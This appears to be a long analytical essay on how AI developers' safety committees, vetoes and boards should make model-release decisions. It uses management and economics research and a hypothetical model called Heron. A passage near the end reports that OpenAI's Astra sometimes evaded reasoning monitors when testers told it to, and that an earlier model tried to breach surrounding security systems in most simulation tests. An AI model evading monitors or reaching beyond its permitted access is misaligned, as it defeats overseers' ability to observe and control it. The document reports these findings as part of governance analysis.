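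They used "politics" to mean the often covert things executives do to gain influence, such as withholding information, controlling the agenda, and lobbying or forming alliances in private. They did not count a shouting match in a meeting if everyone was there and had the facts. The executives rated one another's influence and reported how often they formed alliances, both on scales from 0 to 10. The firms' names in the table are pseudonyms.

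| Firm | Chief executive's power | Lead over next most powerful executive | Frequency of alliances | Rank for disagreement (1 = most) | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 3 | No growth |
| Alpha | 9.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6 | Sales fell 1%; profitability rose |
| Cowboy | 9.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 2 | Closed |
| Neutron | 9.1 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 5 | Went bankrupt |
| Omicron | 8.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 8 | Sales rose 50%; became profitable |
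| Promise | 8.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7 | Sales rose 500%; still lost money |
| Forefront | 8.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4 | Sold shares to the public |
| Zap | 7.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 1 | Sales rose 50%; sold shares to the public |

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois classed the top four firms as politically active. The chief executives of these firms had much more power than anyone else. The level of disagreement did not separate the political firms from the others, since Zap's executives disagreed the most and engaged in almost no politics.

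The chairman of First wanted to change the company's name. His vice presidents thought he had dropped the idea, but he kept considering it privately and brought it up again only three weeks before deciding. They responded by lobbying the president, who ranked between them and the chairman. The head of marketing brought in consultants to argue against the change, because he expected the chairman to dismiss any objections from him as foot-dragging. Several vice presidents also held regular "outlaw staff meetings" without the chairman. They did not enjoy any of this, but thought it was the only way to get anything done.

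Part of the harm to the company was lost information. Alpha's president decided to build an IBM-compatible product over everyone's objections. The heads of sales and research were particularly opposed, but they belonged to different alliances and never opposed it together. The head of research even believed that the head of sales supported the product. Something similar could happen at Heron if the heads of legal and security took their doubts to the chief executive separately. She would hear two isolated complaints, and neither executive would know that the other had complained.

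Executives in the political firms teamed up with people of a similar age or rank, with old colleagues, or with whoever had the next office, and these alliances seldom depended on the issue. First's heads of finance and manufacturing were school friends, at least 15 years younger than the rest of the team. A committee's chair therefore has to worry about personal loyalties as well as departmental ones, and a list of the departments represented would not reveal the personal ones.

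The table makes the firms look more clearly divided than the evidence supports. Forefront scored 4.4 for alliances and Alpha 4.5, so the scores barely separate political from non-political firms, and the classification relies on what executives said in interviews. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois also developed their theory from these eight firms, so the same firms cannot be used to test it. It is unclear, too, whether politics caused the poor results. Neutron was already weak when its new president took charge, and a failing company may well give more power to one person.

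Omicron is more persuasive evidence because it had recently replaced a domineering chief executive with an easygoing one, and its executives reported that politics was fading. The next year its sales rose by half and it went from a loss to a profit. But a new chief executive changes many things at once, so the improvement may not have come from sharing power.

Computer firms of the 1980s resemble AI developers in some ways. Technology and competitors changed abruptly, and executives had to act on information that was often wrong or out of date. The leading AI developers are far larger, though, and answer to more outsiders. The most important similarity is the concentration of power. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it. If the pattern from the eight firms holds, the group's members will have reason to take their real arguments to the chief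 executive in private.

### Consensus with qualification

A chief executive can make the final decision without provoking this behaviour. At Zap, the executives were divided over whether to sell shares to the public or raise money through an alliance with another company. The whole team debated it, and then the president chose the alliance. The head of engineering still thought the president was wrong but saw no point in lobbying, since everyone already knew his view.

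A vice president at Promise called this approach "consensus with qualification". The team discusses the question openly, with all the information available, and tries to agree. If it can't, the chief executive decides, often together with the vice president whose area is most affected. *How Management Teams Can Have a Good Fight* (Eisenhardt, Kahwajy and Bourgeois, 1997) later gave managers similar advice, including focusing on facts, setting common goals and balancing power within the team. A Health Progress summary of the article warns that teams that insist on unanimity often end up frustrated. In that summary, the "senior member" decides, and there is no mention of the relevant vice president.

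Heron's release date would depend on which rule applies. If the decision belongs to the executive whose area is most affected, the head of product can claim it as a product launch and keep 1 March, but the head of safety can also claim it as a question of risk and take the six weeks. If it belongs to the most senior person, the chief executive decides. Consensus with qualification therefore works only if everyone knows beforehand who the responsible executive is, and in safety decisions two people can plausibly claim that role.

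Eisenhardt and Bourgeois think open argument worked at firms like Zap because every executive needed the company to survive, so they all looked for the best decision. They contrast this with dividing a budget, where one department's gain is another's loss. A safety committee faces both kinds of problem because its members share an interest in avoiding a scandal that could ruin the company, but compete for the twelve engineers who could build Heron's monitoring system.

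Zap's head of engineering could also accept being overruled because a bad decision would mainly harm the company. When a decision may harm people outside the company, a head of safety who is content to have been heard is less reassuring. The head of safety may need to keep objecting or take the matter to the board.

Open discussion need not be slow. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making fast strategic decisions in high-velocity environments*, also studied eight microcomputer firms and found that fast decision-makers used more information and developed more alternatives than slow ones. Heron's release to 300 vetted companies was one such alternative, and a committee that debated only the 1 March and mid-April dates would have missed it. A chief executive who uses OpenAI's rule against "filibustering" to save time may end the discussion before anyone proposes the option that would settle the dispute.

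All of this research draws on only a few companies. Eisenhardt (2021) recalls in *What is the Eisenhardt Method really* that she and Bourgeois planned a statistical study of 90 companies but ended up studying 12 closely.

### Does disagreement help a team?

Far more data exists on whether teams that argue do better work. Researchers usually distinguish *task conflict* (disagreement about the work) from *relationship conflict* (personal friction). In the 1990s many came to believe that task conflict helped teams, and management textbooks taught this. Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have since tested that belief.

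*Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) combined 30 studies and found that task conflict and relationship conflict were both associated with worse performance. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) covered 116 studies and 8,880 groups, and its results for task conflict were less negative. The largest analysis, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun), covered 268 separate samples.

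The table shows the average correlation between each kind of conflict and team performance. A correlation of −1 means that more conflict always went with proportionately worse performance, and 0 means there was no linear relationship.

| Meta-analysis | Task conflict | Relationship conflict |
|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* | −0.01 | −0.16 |
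| Yuan and colleagues | −0.09 | −0.28 |

With an average correlation of −0.09, differences in task conflict would account for less than 1% of the differences in performance. But Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.48 and +0.30 in the middle 80% of situations, so arguing about the work apparently helps some teams and badly hurts others.

The evidence that executive teams, such as a safety committee, especially benefit from task conflict is now weak. De Wit, Greer and Jehn reported a more favourable link between task conflict and performance in top management teams than in teams lower down. But Yuan and colleagues, with more than twice as many samples on task conflict, found no noticeable difference between top teams and others.

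The kind of argument seems to matter more than the rank of the people having it. Task conflict did more harm where it was closely tied to relationship conflict, as it often is. On Heron's committee, "your practice networks were unrealistic" can easily turn into "you always exaggerate". Yuan and colleagues also found that performance had a correlation of −0.33 with disputes over who should do what and −0.38 with disputes over status within the team, though the status figure comes from only 15 samples. A committee whose members don't know who has the final say is likely to have both kinds of dispute, which is a reason to settle decision rights in advance, even if they are imperfect.

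These are all correlations, and some teams may argue because they are already failing. Every study that De Dreu and Weingart combined measured conflict that arose on its own, rather than creating it on purpose. Conflict also looks more harmful when team members rate their own performance, perhaps because people who are unhappy with their team rate everything about it poorly.

De Dreu and Weingart cite research by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members preferred different options before the discussion began. In an experiment by Carnevale and Probst, people who expected a hostile negotiation were less flexible and creative than people who expected no conflict, while those who expected a cooperative negotiation were more so. A committee could use both results by having members write down their views before they meet and by keeping the meeting civil.

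It is less clear what good "performance" would mean for a safety committee. Researchers studying teams have measured decision quality, innovation, profits, and how well a team meets its goals. A committee that delays three launches in a year might look ineffective to the product department even if it did what the company needed.

### How far this carries over to AI developers

Donald Hambrick, who studies top executives, coined the term *behavioural integration* for the degree to which a top management group acts as a team. An integrated group shares information freely, works together and makes decisions jointly. Hambrick thought that many top teams were barely teams, because each executive ran a separate department and dealt mainly with the chief executive. A safety committee could meet every week and still not act as a team if the important test results reached the chief executive by another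 route.

Integration makes it harder for a department to act alone, but it does not determine what the team as a whole wants. A close-knit group could share every test result, discuss Heron frankly and still unanimously release it too early, because executives who set aside their departments' interests may still think like owners of the company.

Shares in the company encourage executives to act in its interest, and AI executives often hold a lot of them. Suppose the head of safety owns 0.1% of Heron's developer. His share of the delay's $60 million cost is then $60,000. He expects the delay to avoid $100 million in damage, but if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of that, his share of the saving is $10,000. He would personally be $50,000 better off if Heron were released on 1 March, so his shares give him a reason to side with the head of sales, even though he thinks the delay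 is worth it for society as a whole.

However, an attack might cost shareholders much more than compensation, because customers and investors could lose confidence in the company. The head of safety estimates that the delay lowers the chance of an attack by one percentage point, so shareholders gain from it if an attack would cost them more than $6 billion, which is only 2% of the value of a company worth $300 billion. Whether owning shares makes executives reckless or careful therefore depends on how far they expect the share price to fall after a disaster. A bonus for launching on time simply discourages delay. If the head of product would lose $200,000 by missing 1 March, a 0.1% stake in the company is unlikely to change their mind.

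People do not always act in their own financial interest. Zap's head of manufacturing would have profited immensely if the company had sold shares to the public, yet he told Eisenhardt and Bourgeois that he was satisfied just to have raised the issue. This is one man's account of his own motives, but it suggests that a fair hearing can also matter to executives.

Many AI executives also have a long history together. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked together at OpenAI. In the computer firms, shared history sometimes produced cliques. Omicron's chairman and two of its vice presidents had founded the company together and remained close allies even as the rest of the team became less political. Many of Promise's executives had also worked together before, but they formed no lasting alliances. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois attributed the difference to whether power was concentrated at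 the top.

A head of safety who helped found the company may be able to tell the chief executive things that a newcomer would not dare to say. A recently hired head of security may find that the founders have already settled a question informally, outside the committee. Both can happen on the same committee, and its written rules would not show either.

The old studies are least helpful when one person leads both research and safety. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become its Responsible Scaling Officer. Dearborn and Simon sorted each manager into a single group, so their experiment cannot show which of two responsibilities would dominate.

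Lawrence and Lorsch's work adds to the case for this arrangement, because the officer could act as a go-between and researchers may accept a delay more readily from a fellow researcher. But someone who has spent years trying to make models more capable may have the blind spots that Beyer and colleagues describe, and would have nobody of equal rank to point them out.

Combining the roles also makes disagreement harder to see. When separate heads of research and safety disagree, the committee hears both arguments and can ask each head for evidence, but a person who holds both jobs does much of the weighing before the meeting, and colleagues may hear only the conclusion. Anthropic's practice of having other staff criticise the draft Risk Report helps because they can put in writing an objection that the officer might have considered and dismissed alone.

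## What changes if the safety department advises, votes or holds a veto?

If the safety department can only advise, the chief executive can ignore it, and if it has one vote among several, its colleagues can outvote it. A veto lets the department stop more unsafe models, but it also leads to more delays for safe ones and can make other departments less careful or less open. Economic theory suggests that a veto is worth having despite these drawbacks when an unsafe release would do far more harm than a delay and the safety department is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Theory is less useful when the chief executive is the one taking too much risk, because most economists who study these questions assume that the person at the top has the right goals.

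### How many approvals should a release need?

Reviewers make mistakes even when they all want the same thing, and the voting rule affects which kind of mistake the committee makes more often. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes a committee whose members judge projects separately and report only yes or no. If the committee requires more yes votes, it approves fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones.

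Suppose Heron's developer has three reviewers, from research, security and safety. Each independently clears a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If all three must approve, a safe model passes with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. If two approvals are enough, it can also pass when exactly one reviewer refuses. This can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.9² × 0.1, which adds 24.3 percentage points for a total of 97.2%.

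If n reviewers each approve with probability p, the chance of at least k approvals is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ over j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n.

| Approvals needed | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| One of three | 99.9% | 48.8% |

Requiring a third approval stops another 9.6% of unsafe models and holds back another 24.3% of safe ones. It is worth doing if

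(u × L) / (s × G) > 24.3 / 9.6 ≈ 2.5

where u and s are the shares of submitted models that are unsafe and safe, L is the average loss from releasing an unsafe model, and G is the gain from releasing a safe one. Suppose that nine in ten models are safe and that releasing a safe one on time is worth $60 million, the cost of Heron's delay. Unanimity then beats a majority vote if an unsafe release costs more than about $1.4 billion on average. Since an attack with Heron's help would do $10 billion of damage, this means that an unsafe model would need at least a 14% chance of leading to one.

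By the same calculation, requiring only one approval is the best rule only if the ratio is below about 0.07. A company that lets any one person approve a project should therefore be working on projects where mistakes do little harm. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) called this structure a polyarchy in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that a simple majority is best when reviewers are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and a project chosen at random would break even. The worse the projects, the more approvals a committee should require. If reviewers remain equally prone to both errors but become more accurate, the best rule moves back towards a majority, so a company with good reviewers has less need for unanimity.

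Collecting approvals one after another saves work, because reviewing stops at the first refusal. An unsafe model would need 1.24 reviews on average instead of three. But sequential review takes longer, and Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can be costly when competitors are racing for the same prize.

A veto for the safety reviewer alone is a compromise between majority and unanimity. If a release needs two approvals, one of them from safety, 89.1% of safe models and 7.2% of unsafe ones pass. If the safety reviewer is no more accurate than the others, this rule blocks as many safe models per unsafe model stopped as unanimity does, and giving the veto to research would work equally well. If the safety reviewer clears only 5% of unsafe models, the veto is easier to justify, because the ratio only has to exceed 2.1. But if the same reviewer also clears only 60% of safe models, the ratio has to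 exceed 8.5. The veto should therefore go to the most accurate reviewer, who may not be the most cautious one.

Deimen (2023) similarly concludes that when a company's division managers have different information and different amounts at stake, the better-informed division can be the right one to decide, even if it has less to gain or lose. This strengthens the case for giving authority to the safety department, which has no revenue of its own but may know the most about what a model can do.

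### When every reviewer reads the same test results

The 0.8% figure holds only if the three reviewers' mistakes are independent. Heron's reviewers all read the same report, which puts the filter's failure rate at 3%. If real attackers know a trick that the hired specialists never tried, the research, security and safety reviewers will all make the same mistake.

Suppose that for one unsafe model in ten, the tests miss the danger and everyone approves. For the other nine, each reviewer independently has an 11% chance of approving. Each reviewer still approves 20% of unsafe models overall, but the voting rule makes much less difference. In the last column of the table, the reviewers repeat what the tests indicate.

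| Approvals needed | Unsafe models that pass: separate mistakes | Tests mislead everyone in one case in ten | All three follow the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| One of three | 48.8% | 36.8% | 20% |

When the tests are partly misleading, requiring unanimity instead of a majority stops only another 3% of unsafe models. If the reviewers still judge safe models independently, unanimity holds back as many safe models as it did before. Requiring it is then worthwhile only if an unsafe release costs more than about $4.4 billion on average, instead of $1.4 billion.

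More reviewers would not help much. Sah (1991) discusses an engineering theorem that enough unreliable parts, properly arranged, make a completely reliable system, but points out that this requires an infinite number of parts. Even that is not enough when the parts share a flaw. If Heron's developer required a thousand reviewers to agree unanimously, it would still release the one unsafe model in ten that its tests miss, because all the reviewers would rely on the same tests. A second set of tests, designed by people who have not seen the first, would improve safety more than a seventh reviewer would.

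If the safety department relies on test results produced by the research department, its veto protects against a careless reading of those results but not against a bad test.

### Should the chief executive listen or delegate?

The reviewers in these examples have different beliefs but the same goals, whereas Heron's managers differ in both. Economists usually study this with a theory of "cheap talk", advice that takes no effort to give and that nobody can check, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) applies the theory to the question of when a boss should hand a decision to a better-informed subordinate instead of asking for advice.

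Suppose that the best delay for Heron is equally likely to be any length from zero to ten weeks. The head of safety knows the best length, but the chief executive knows only the range. The head of safety always wants one week more than is best for the company. If the chief executive lets him decide, every delay will be one week too long.

If the executive keeps the decision and the head of safety only advises her, he has a reason to exaggerate. She expects this, so when he names the number of weeks he wants, she subtracts one. He foresees that and adds two, so she subtracts two, and soon she learns nothing from his number.

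A vaguer statement can still be credible. He could call the necessary delay "short" if it is under three weeks and "long" otherwise. She would respond with the middle of the range he reported, which is 1.5 weeks for "short" and 6.5 weeks for "long". If the necessary delay is exactly three weeks, he wants four, which is 2.5 weeks from either response. Below three weeks he does better by saying "short", and above it by saying "long", so he has no reason to lie.

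The mathematics measures delays on a scale from 0 to 1, so that one week is 0.1, and measures cost as the average squared error. If b is the head of safety's bias, delegating costs b². Listening costs

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

where N is the largest number of different statements he can credibly make. It is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The first term is the cost of vagueness. The second is an extra cost that arises because his bias makes the ranges unequal, as with three weeks and seven weeks here.

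| Bias of the head of safety | Credible statements | Cost of delegating | Cost of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (b = 0.1) | 2 | 0.010 (typically 1.0 week off) | 0.031 (typically 1.8 weeks off) |
| Three weeks (b = 0.3) | 1 | 0.090 (typically 3.0 weeks off) | 0.083 (typically 2.9 weeks off) |

With a one-week bias, the chief executive does better to let the slightly overcautious expert decide than to rely on his vague advice. With a three-week bias, the expert cannot credibly tell her anything useful, and she does better to ignore him and choose five weeks, which is sometimes far off but is right on average. In this example, delegation stops being worthwhile at a bias of about 2.9 weeks. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control.

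Dessein also found cases in which the boss should delegate to an intermediary. For example, a developer might give the decision to a senior executive who is a little more cautious than the chief executive and a little less cautious than the head of safety.

#### When the only choices are yes and no

Dessein's result depends on the decision having many possible answers. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) finds that the result changes when a boss can only accept or reject a project. If she has no information of her own but trusts her adviser enough to follow the recommendation, listening and delegating lead to the same decisions. The adviser in the paper is biased towards acceptance, like Heron's head of product. A stronger bias leads the boss to approve more bad projects, until it is so strong that she stops listening.

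A decision-maker who has evidence of her own does better by taking advice than by delegating the decision. She can reject a project that looks terrible to her, accept one that looks excellent, and follow the adviser's recommendation on the rest. Graded recommendations, such as "yes", "doubtful" and "no", help her more. This favours written advice with reasons over a bare vote.

Garfagnini and colleagues also found that the boss strictly prefers advice to a vote in which both people must agree. One reason is that people approve more readily when they know somebody else must approve too. An example using their simple pattern of evidence shows how large this effect can be.

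1. Each reviewer sees evidence that amounts to a score between 0 and 1. A safe model scores below s with probability s², and an unsafe one scores above s with probability (1 − s)². The stakes are balanced, so that releasing a random model would break even.
2. A reviewer who decides alone should approve any score above 0.5. Then 75% of safe models and 25% of unsafe ones pass.
3. The company adds a second reviewer with separate evidence and requires both to approve. If both kept the 0.5 standard, 56% of safe models and 6% of unsafe ones would pass.
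4. But each reviewer's approval matters only if the other one also approves, and the other's approval is itself a sign that the model is safe. Both therefore lower their standard to 0.33. Now 79% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass.

With balanced stakes, lowering the standard makes sense because both figures are better than with one reviewer. The danger is that the company expects a rate of 6% and gets 20%. A biased reviewer lowers the standard further. If the head of product counts the gains from a release double, he approves models that score above 0.33 when he decides alone and above 0.17 when safety must also approve. The safety reviewer can compensate by raising their standard to 0.41, but 24% of unsafe models still pass.

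Sah and Stiglitz treat each reviewer's error rates as fixed, which they show is reasonable if each reviewer sees only a good or bad signal that is right more often than not. Evidence about an AI model is richer than that, so a safety veto will probably protect the company less than their formula suggests.

#### A right to refuse

Economists also use "veto" for a boss's right to refuse whatever a subordinate proposes. This is a limited form of delegation, because the subordinate chooses the plan but must keep it acceptable to the boss. Dessein found that keeping this right usually leaves the boss worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict between the two is extreme. Marino (2007) disputes this in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. According to Garfagnini and colleagues, he argues that the possibility of refusal can stop a subordinate from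 proposing certain poor projects, even when the subordinate's bias is small.

In both accounts, the person who can refuse a proposal knows less than the person who makes it. Moving the right to refuse from the chief executive to a safety department may fix that, because the department can run its own tests. Dessein's warning applies more strongly to a department that has to ask the researchers what their model can do.

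The effect of a veto also depends on what happens after a refusal. Garfagnini and colleagues cite work by Mylovanov in which a boss who chooses this fallback carefully can use a right of refusal to get the best achievable result. The head of safety may hesitate to refuse Heron over a moderate risk if refusal means holding it back indefinitely. He can refuse more readily if Heron would still go to 300 vetted companies, and the head of product then has less reason to fight him.

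### Who has real authority?

A formal veto may mean little if its holder does not know enough to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their theory, a boss and a subordinate can each spend effort finding out which project is best. The boss chooses her own favourite if she has learned enough, but if she has learned nothing, she approves whatever the subordinate suggests for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority.

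Heron's lead tester might therefore have more influence than her position suggests, at least until the chief executive starts reading the test results herself. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss is more likely to approve without checking when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent. A safety department that has a veto but only two days to review a model is in much the same position, so research or product may be making the decision in practice.

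People also have less reason to look for information when someone else can overrule them. Suppose the chief executive learns enough to decide on her own in a share E of cases. The safety team gets a benefit V from its own favourite option and, on average, βV from hers. If she has formal authority, the team gains (1 − E)V from a successful investigation. If the team has that authority, it gains (1 − βE)V. With E at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the gain is 0.4V when she has formal authority and 0.7V when the team does.

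The argument also applies to anyone a safety veto can overrule. If Heron's researchers expect the safety department to reach its own conclusion whatever they find, they have less reason to do a month of testing for dangers. They could have more reason to test if the department refuses every release until it sees convincing evidence, because they would then have to produce that evidence.

Aghion and Tirole contrast their theory with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. Some safety rules are similar. Everyone agrees that one engineer should not be able to copy Heron's weights, and a head of security who blocks a release because one could is unlikely to discourage useful research. A veto is more likely to discourage others from investigating when it rests on an open question, such as whether nine successes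 in twenty undefended practice networks make Heron dangerous.

People may also tell a veto holder less than they would tell an adviser. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, subordinates withhold information when their goals differ sharply from those of a boss who could use it to overrule them. When their goals are similar, the boss's authority can instead encourage them to share it. A researcher who notices odd behaviour in Heron might mention it to a safety colleague who can only advise, but keep quiet if the same colleague could stop the launch.

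Disagreement can restrain a chief executive even if nobody has a veto. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) considers one person who chooses a project and another who carries it out, each with their own preferences. Some disagreement between them makes the decision-maker rely more on objective evidence and makes her choices more credible to others, but people are less motivated to work on a project they dislike. An earlier version of the paper concludes that more disagreement is best when the decision-maker has more private information, which fits a chief executive who knows much more than her staff about competitors and investors.

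The twelve engineers who have to build Heron's monitoring system could have this kind of influence. If they think the launch date is reckless, the chief executive has to persuade them or accept worse work. A safety department that only writes reports has less of it, because the launch can go ahead without its help.

### The case for one accountable decision-maker

A head of safety who vetoes Heron is not accountable for the lost $60 million or for customers who switch to a competitor with a weaker filter. The chief executive is accountable for both, and also for an attack, so she has to weigh the losses against the risk of an attack. She can also choose a middle option, such as the release to 300 vetted companies.

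Responsibility gets weaker when more people share it. If six managers must approve, each can rely on the other five to catch problems, and the example with the two reviewers shows that a rational person would do so. After a disaster, all six could truthfully say that they had relied on their colleagues. A chief executive who has accepted the residual risk in writing cannot use that defense, so the board can identify whom to dismiss.

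One decision-maker may also improve the discussion. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) models a group in which two members each have an idea for solving a problem, and each gains something extra if the group picks their own. Under majority rule, both promote their ideas even when they are mediocre, and the group wastes time investigating them. If one of the two is the leader, that person's idea wins unless somebody shows that another is clearly better, so other members speak up mainly when they have a good idea. In this model, the group spends less time arguing and often makes better decisions, even though the leader is as biased as anyone else.

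The argument from openness supports the same conclusion. If researchers are franker with advisers than with people who can block them, a chief executive with a strong advisory team could know more about a model's dangers than a safety department with a veto would. Aghion and Tirole also conclude that a boss should usually delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the subordinate. The release of a company's most powerful model hardly fits that description, because it matters a great deal to the chief executive.

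A chief executive can get some of the benefits of a safety veto without granting one. Garfagnini and colleagues show that a boss can gain by committing to a rule for when she will follow advice, even if the rule makes her ignore some of her own evidence. For instance, a chief executive might promise to accept any recommended delay of up to six weeks unless she explains her refusal to the board. OpenAI's arrangement, in which a group advises and the chief executive decides, would be easier to defend with such a promise.

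Dessein found that majority voting is better than leaving the decision to a leader when conflicts of interest are large and the problem is complex, because the leader becomes dismissive and sticks to their own mediocre ideas. The exception is when an independent moderator makes sure that other proposals get a proper hearing. Decisions about frontier models are complex, and the conflicts can be large. Dessein also assumes that the group has to choose some idea, because doing nothing would be worse than any of them. The theory can therefore help to choose between two plans for releasing Heron, but it does not cover the decision not to release it at all.

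### What a veto protects against

Squared error counts a delay that is a week too short the same as one that is a week too long, which is a poor description of a model that could help attackers. If an error on the short side counts ten times as much as an equal error on the long side, delegating to the head of safety with the three-week bias still gives a loss of 0.090, because all his errors are on the long side. The loss from only listening to him is now about 0.115, even if the chief executive allows for the greater danger of a short delay. This reverses the ranking in the earlier table, so the head of safety should make the decision.

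The same change makes it much more dangerous to delegate to a hasty department. A head of product who always wanted three weeks too few would cause a loss of 0.900. If the chief executive ignored him and chose 7.6 weeks, her best guess, the loss would be about 0.192. So when one kind of error is much worse than the other, knowing the most is not enough reason to give a department the decision. In a catastrophe, the difference between the two errors may be even larger, since the damage could depend on whether a single gap remains open.

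A more basic problem is that these theories judge every arrangement by how well it serves the boss. If Heron's developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage from an attack, the delay that the head of safety wants is worthwhile for society but not for the company. A chief executive who fully believed his advice could therefore still release Heron on 1 March. Better tests would not change her mind, but a veto could delay the release, as could a law that made the company pay for all the damage.

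This is the best reason to give the safety department a veto, but it holds only if the head of safety cares more than the chief executive about harm to outsiders. The head of safety also owns shares, and he may want his next budget approved. He might agree to keep the 1 March date in exchange for the twelve engineers. That bargain would reduce the danger that worried him if the engineers built Heron's monitoring system. But if they went to an unrelated project he had wanted for years, he would have given up the company's protection to benefit his own department.

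Dividing the power among several people does not reliably prevent such deals. Aghion and Tirole note that conflict among several superiors can make a refusal more likely and give each a reason to check the facts personally. But a subordinate may also be able to play them off against each other.

The opposite failure is a safety department that refuses too much. Delays do the department little harm, so it can become like the reviewer who clears only 60% of safe models. The company could limit this problem by confining the veto to release decisions where an unsafe model might cause mass harm, and having the department advise on everything else.

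The chief executive must not be able to take back the safety department's veto when it becomes inconvenient, for instance by replacing the head of safety. Aghion and Tirole trace formal authority to sources such as contracts, company charters and the law. A safety veto needs a source of this kind that the chief executive cannot change alone.

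## What can boards and regulators require of the executives?

At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release that the chief executive has approved. Anthropic's directors can overrule its executives too, and an outside trust can choose most of those directors. Lawmakers have mostly required less. California makes developers publish their procedures and follow them, and the European Union's code of practice asks them to assign responsibilities, but neither gives a safety officer a veto. Directors and regulators get most of their information from the executives they oversee.

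### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) also listed three other directors, led by Bret Taylor, and five of the company's own experts, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman could therefore help write the advice, vote on it as a director and carry it out as chief executive.

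Four months later OpenAI made the committee independent, and Altman left it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

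In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on conditions, not to object to the reorganisation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the clearest statement of the committee's power. The committee can order the company to add safeguards or to stop a release altogether. It can do so even if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so it does not have to show that the executives broke the safety framework.

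This is a veto because the chief executive cannot override it alone. It also goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which predates the memorandum and mentions only the full board as having the power to reverse decisions.

The memorandum also promises the committee a contract with an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A right to approve and a power to halt have different results when the committee does nothing. Suppose Heron's chief executive schedules a release for 1 March and the directors cannot meet until 5 March. The release has to wait if it needs their approval, but it goes ahead on time if they can only halt it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the reorganisation, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers.

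On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. If Heron's developer had this rule, its directors could not consider the $60 million that a six-week delay would cost the company. They could still consider what users would lose by waiting, since the mission is about benefits as well as dangers. A director who wanted to launch might also argue that revenue pays for the mission. The memorandum does not expressly extend the rule to a chief executive who approves a release as a manager.

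### What the committee has done

In late 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He met no pushback, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes.

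The testimony shows that the committee does more than read reports, but not how it would fare in a serious dispute. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respected the committee's authority, or because the delays were short and cheap. The passages of Kolter's account that the coalition quotes do not identify the models or the concerns.

OpenAI has disclosed less about the committee's part in clearing GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, than it did for an earlier model, o1. For o1, OpenAI stated that the committee had reviewed both the launch criteria and the test results. For Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient for release, but neither that document nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions the committee. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів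 відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relays a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, but this does not establish how the committee used that power.

OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Astra also behaved better. In one simulation, Sol tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Someone had to decide whether better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring, even though a model that is harder to monitor is also harder to test. Directors are well placed to judge that question, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether they weighed it themselves or accepted the executives' view.

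### Directors who oversee themselves

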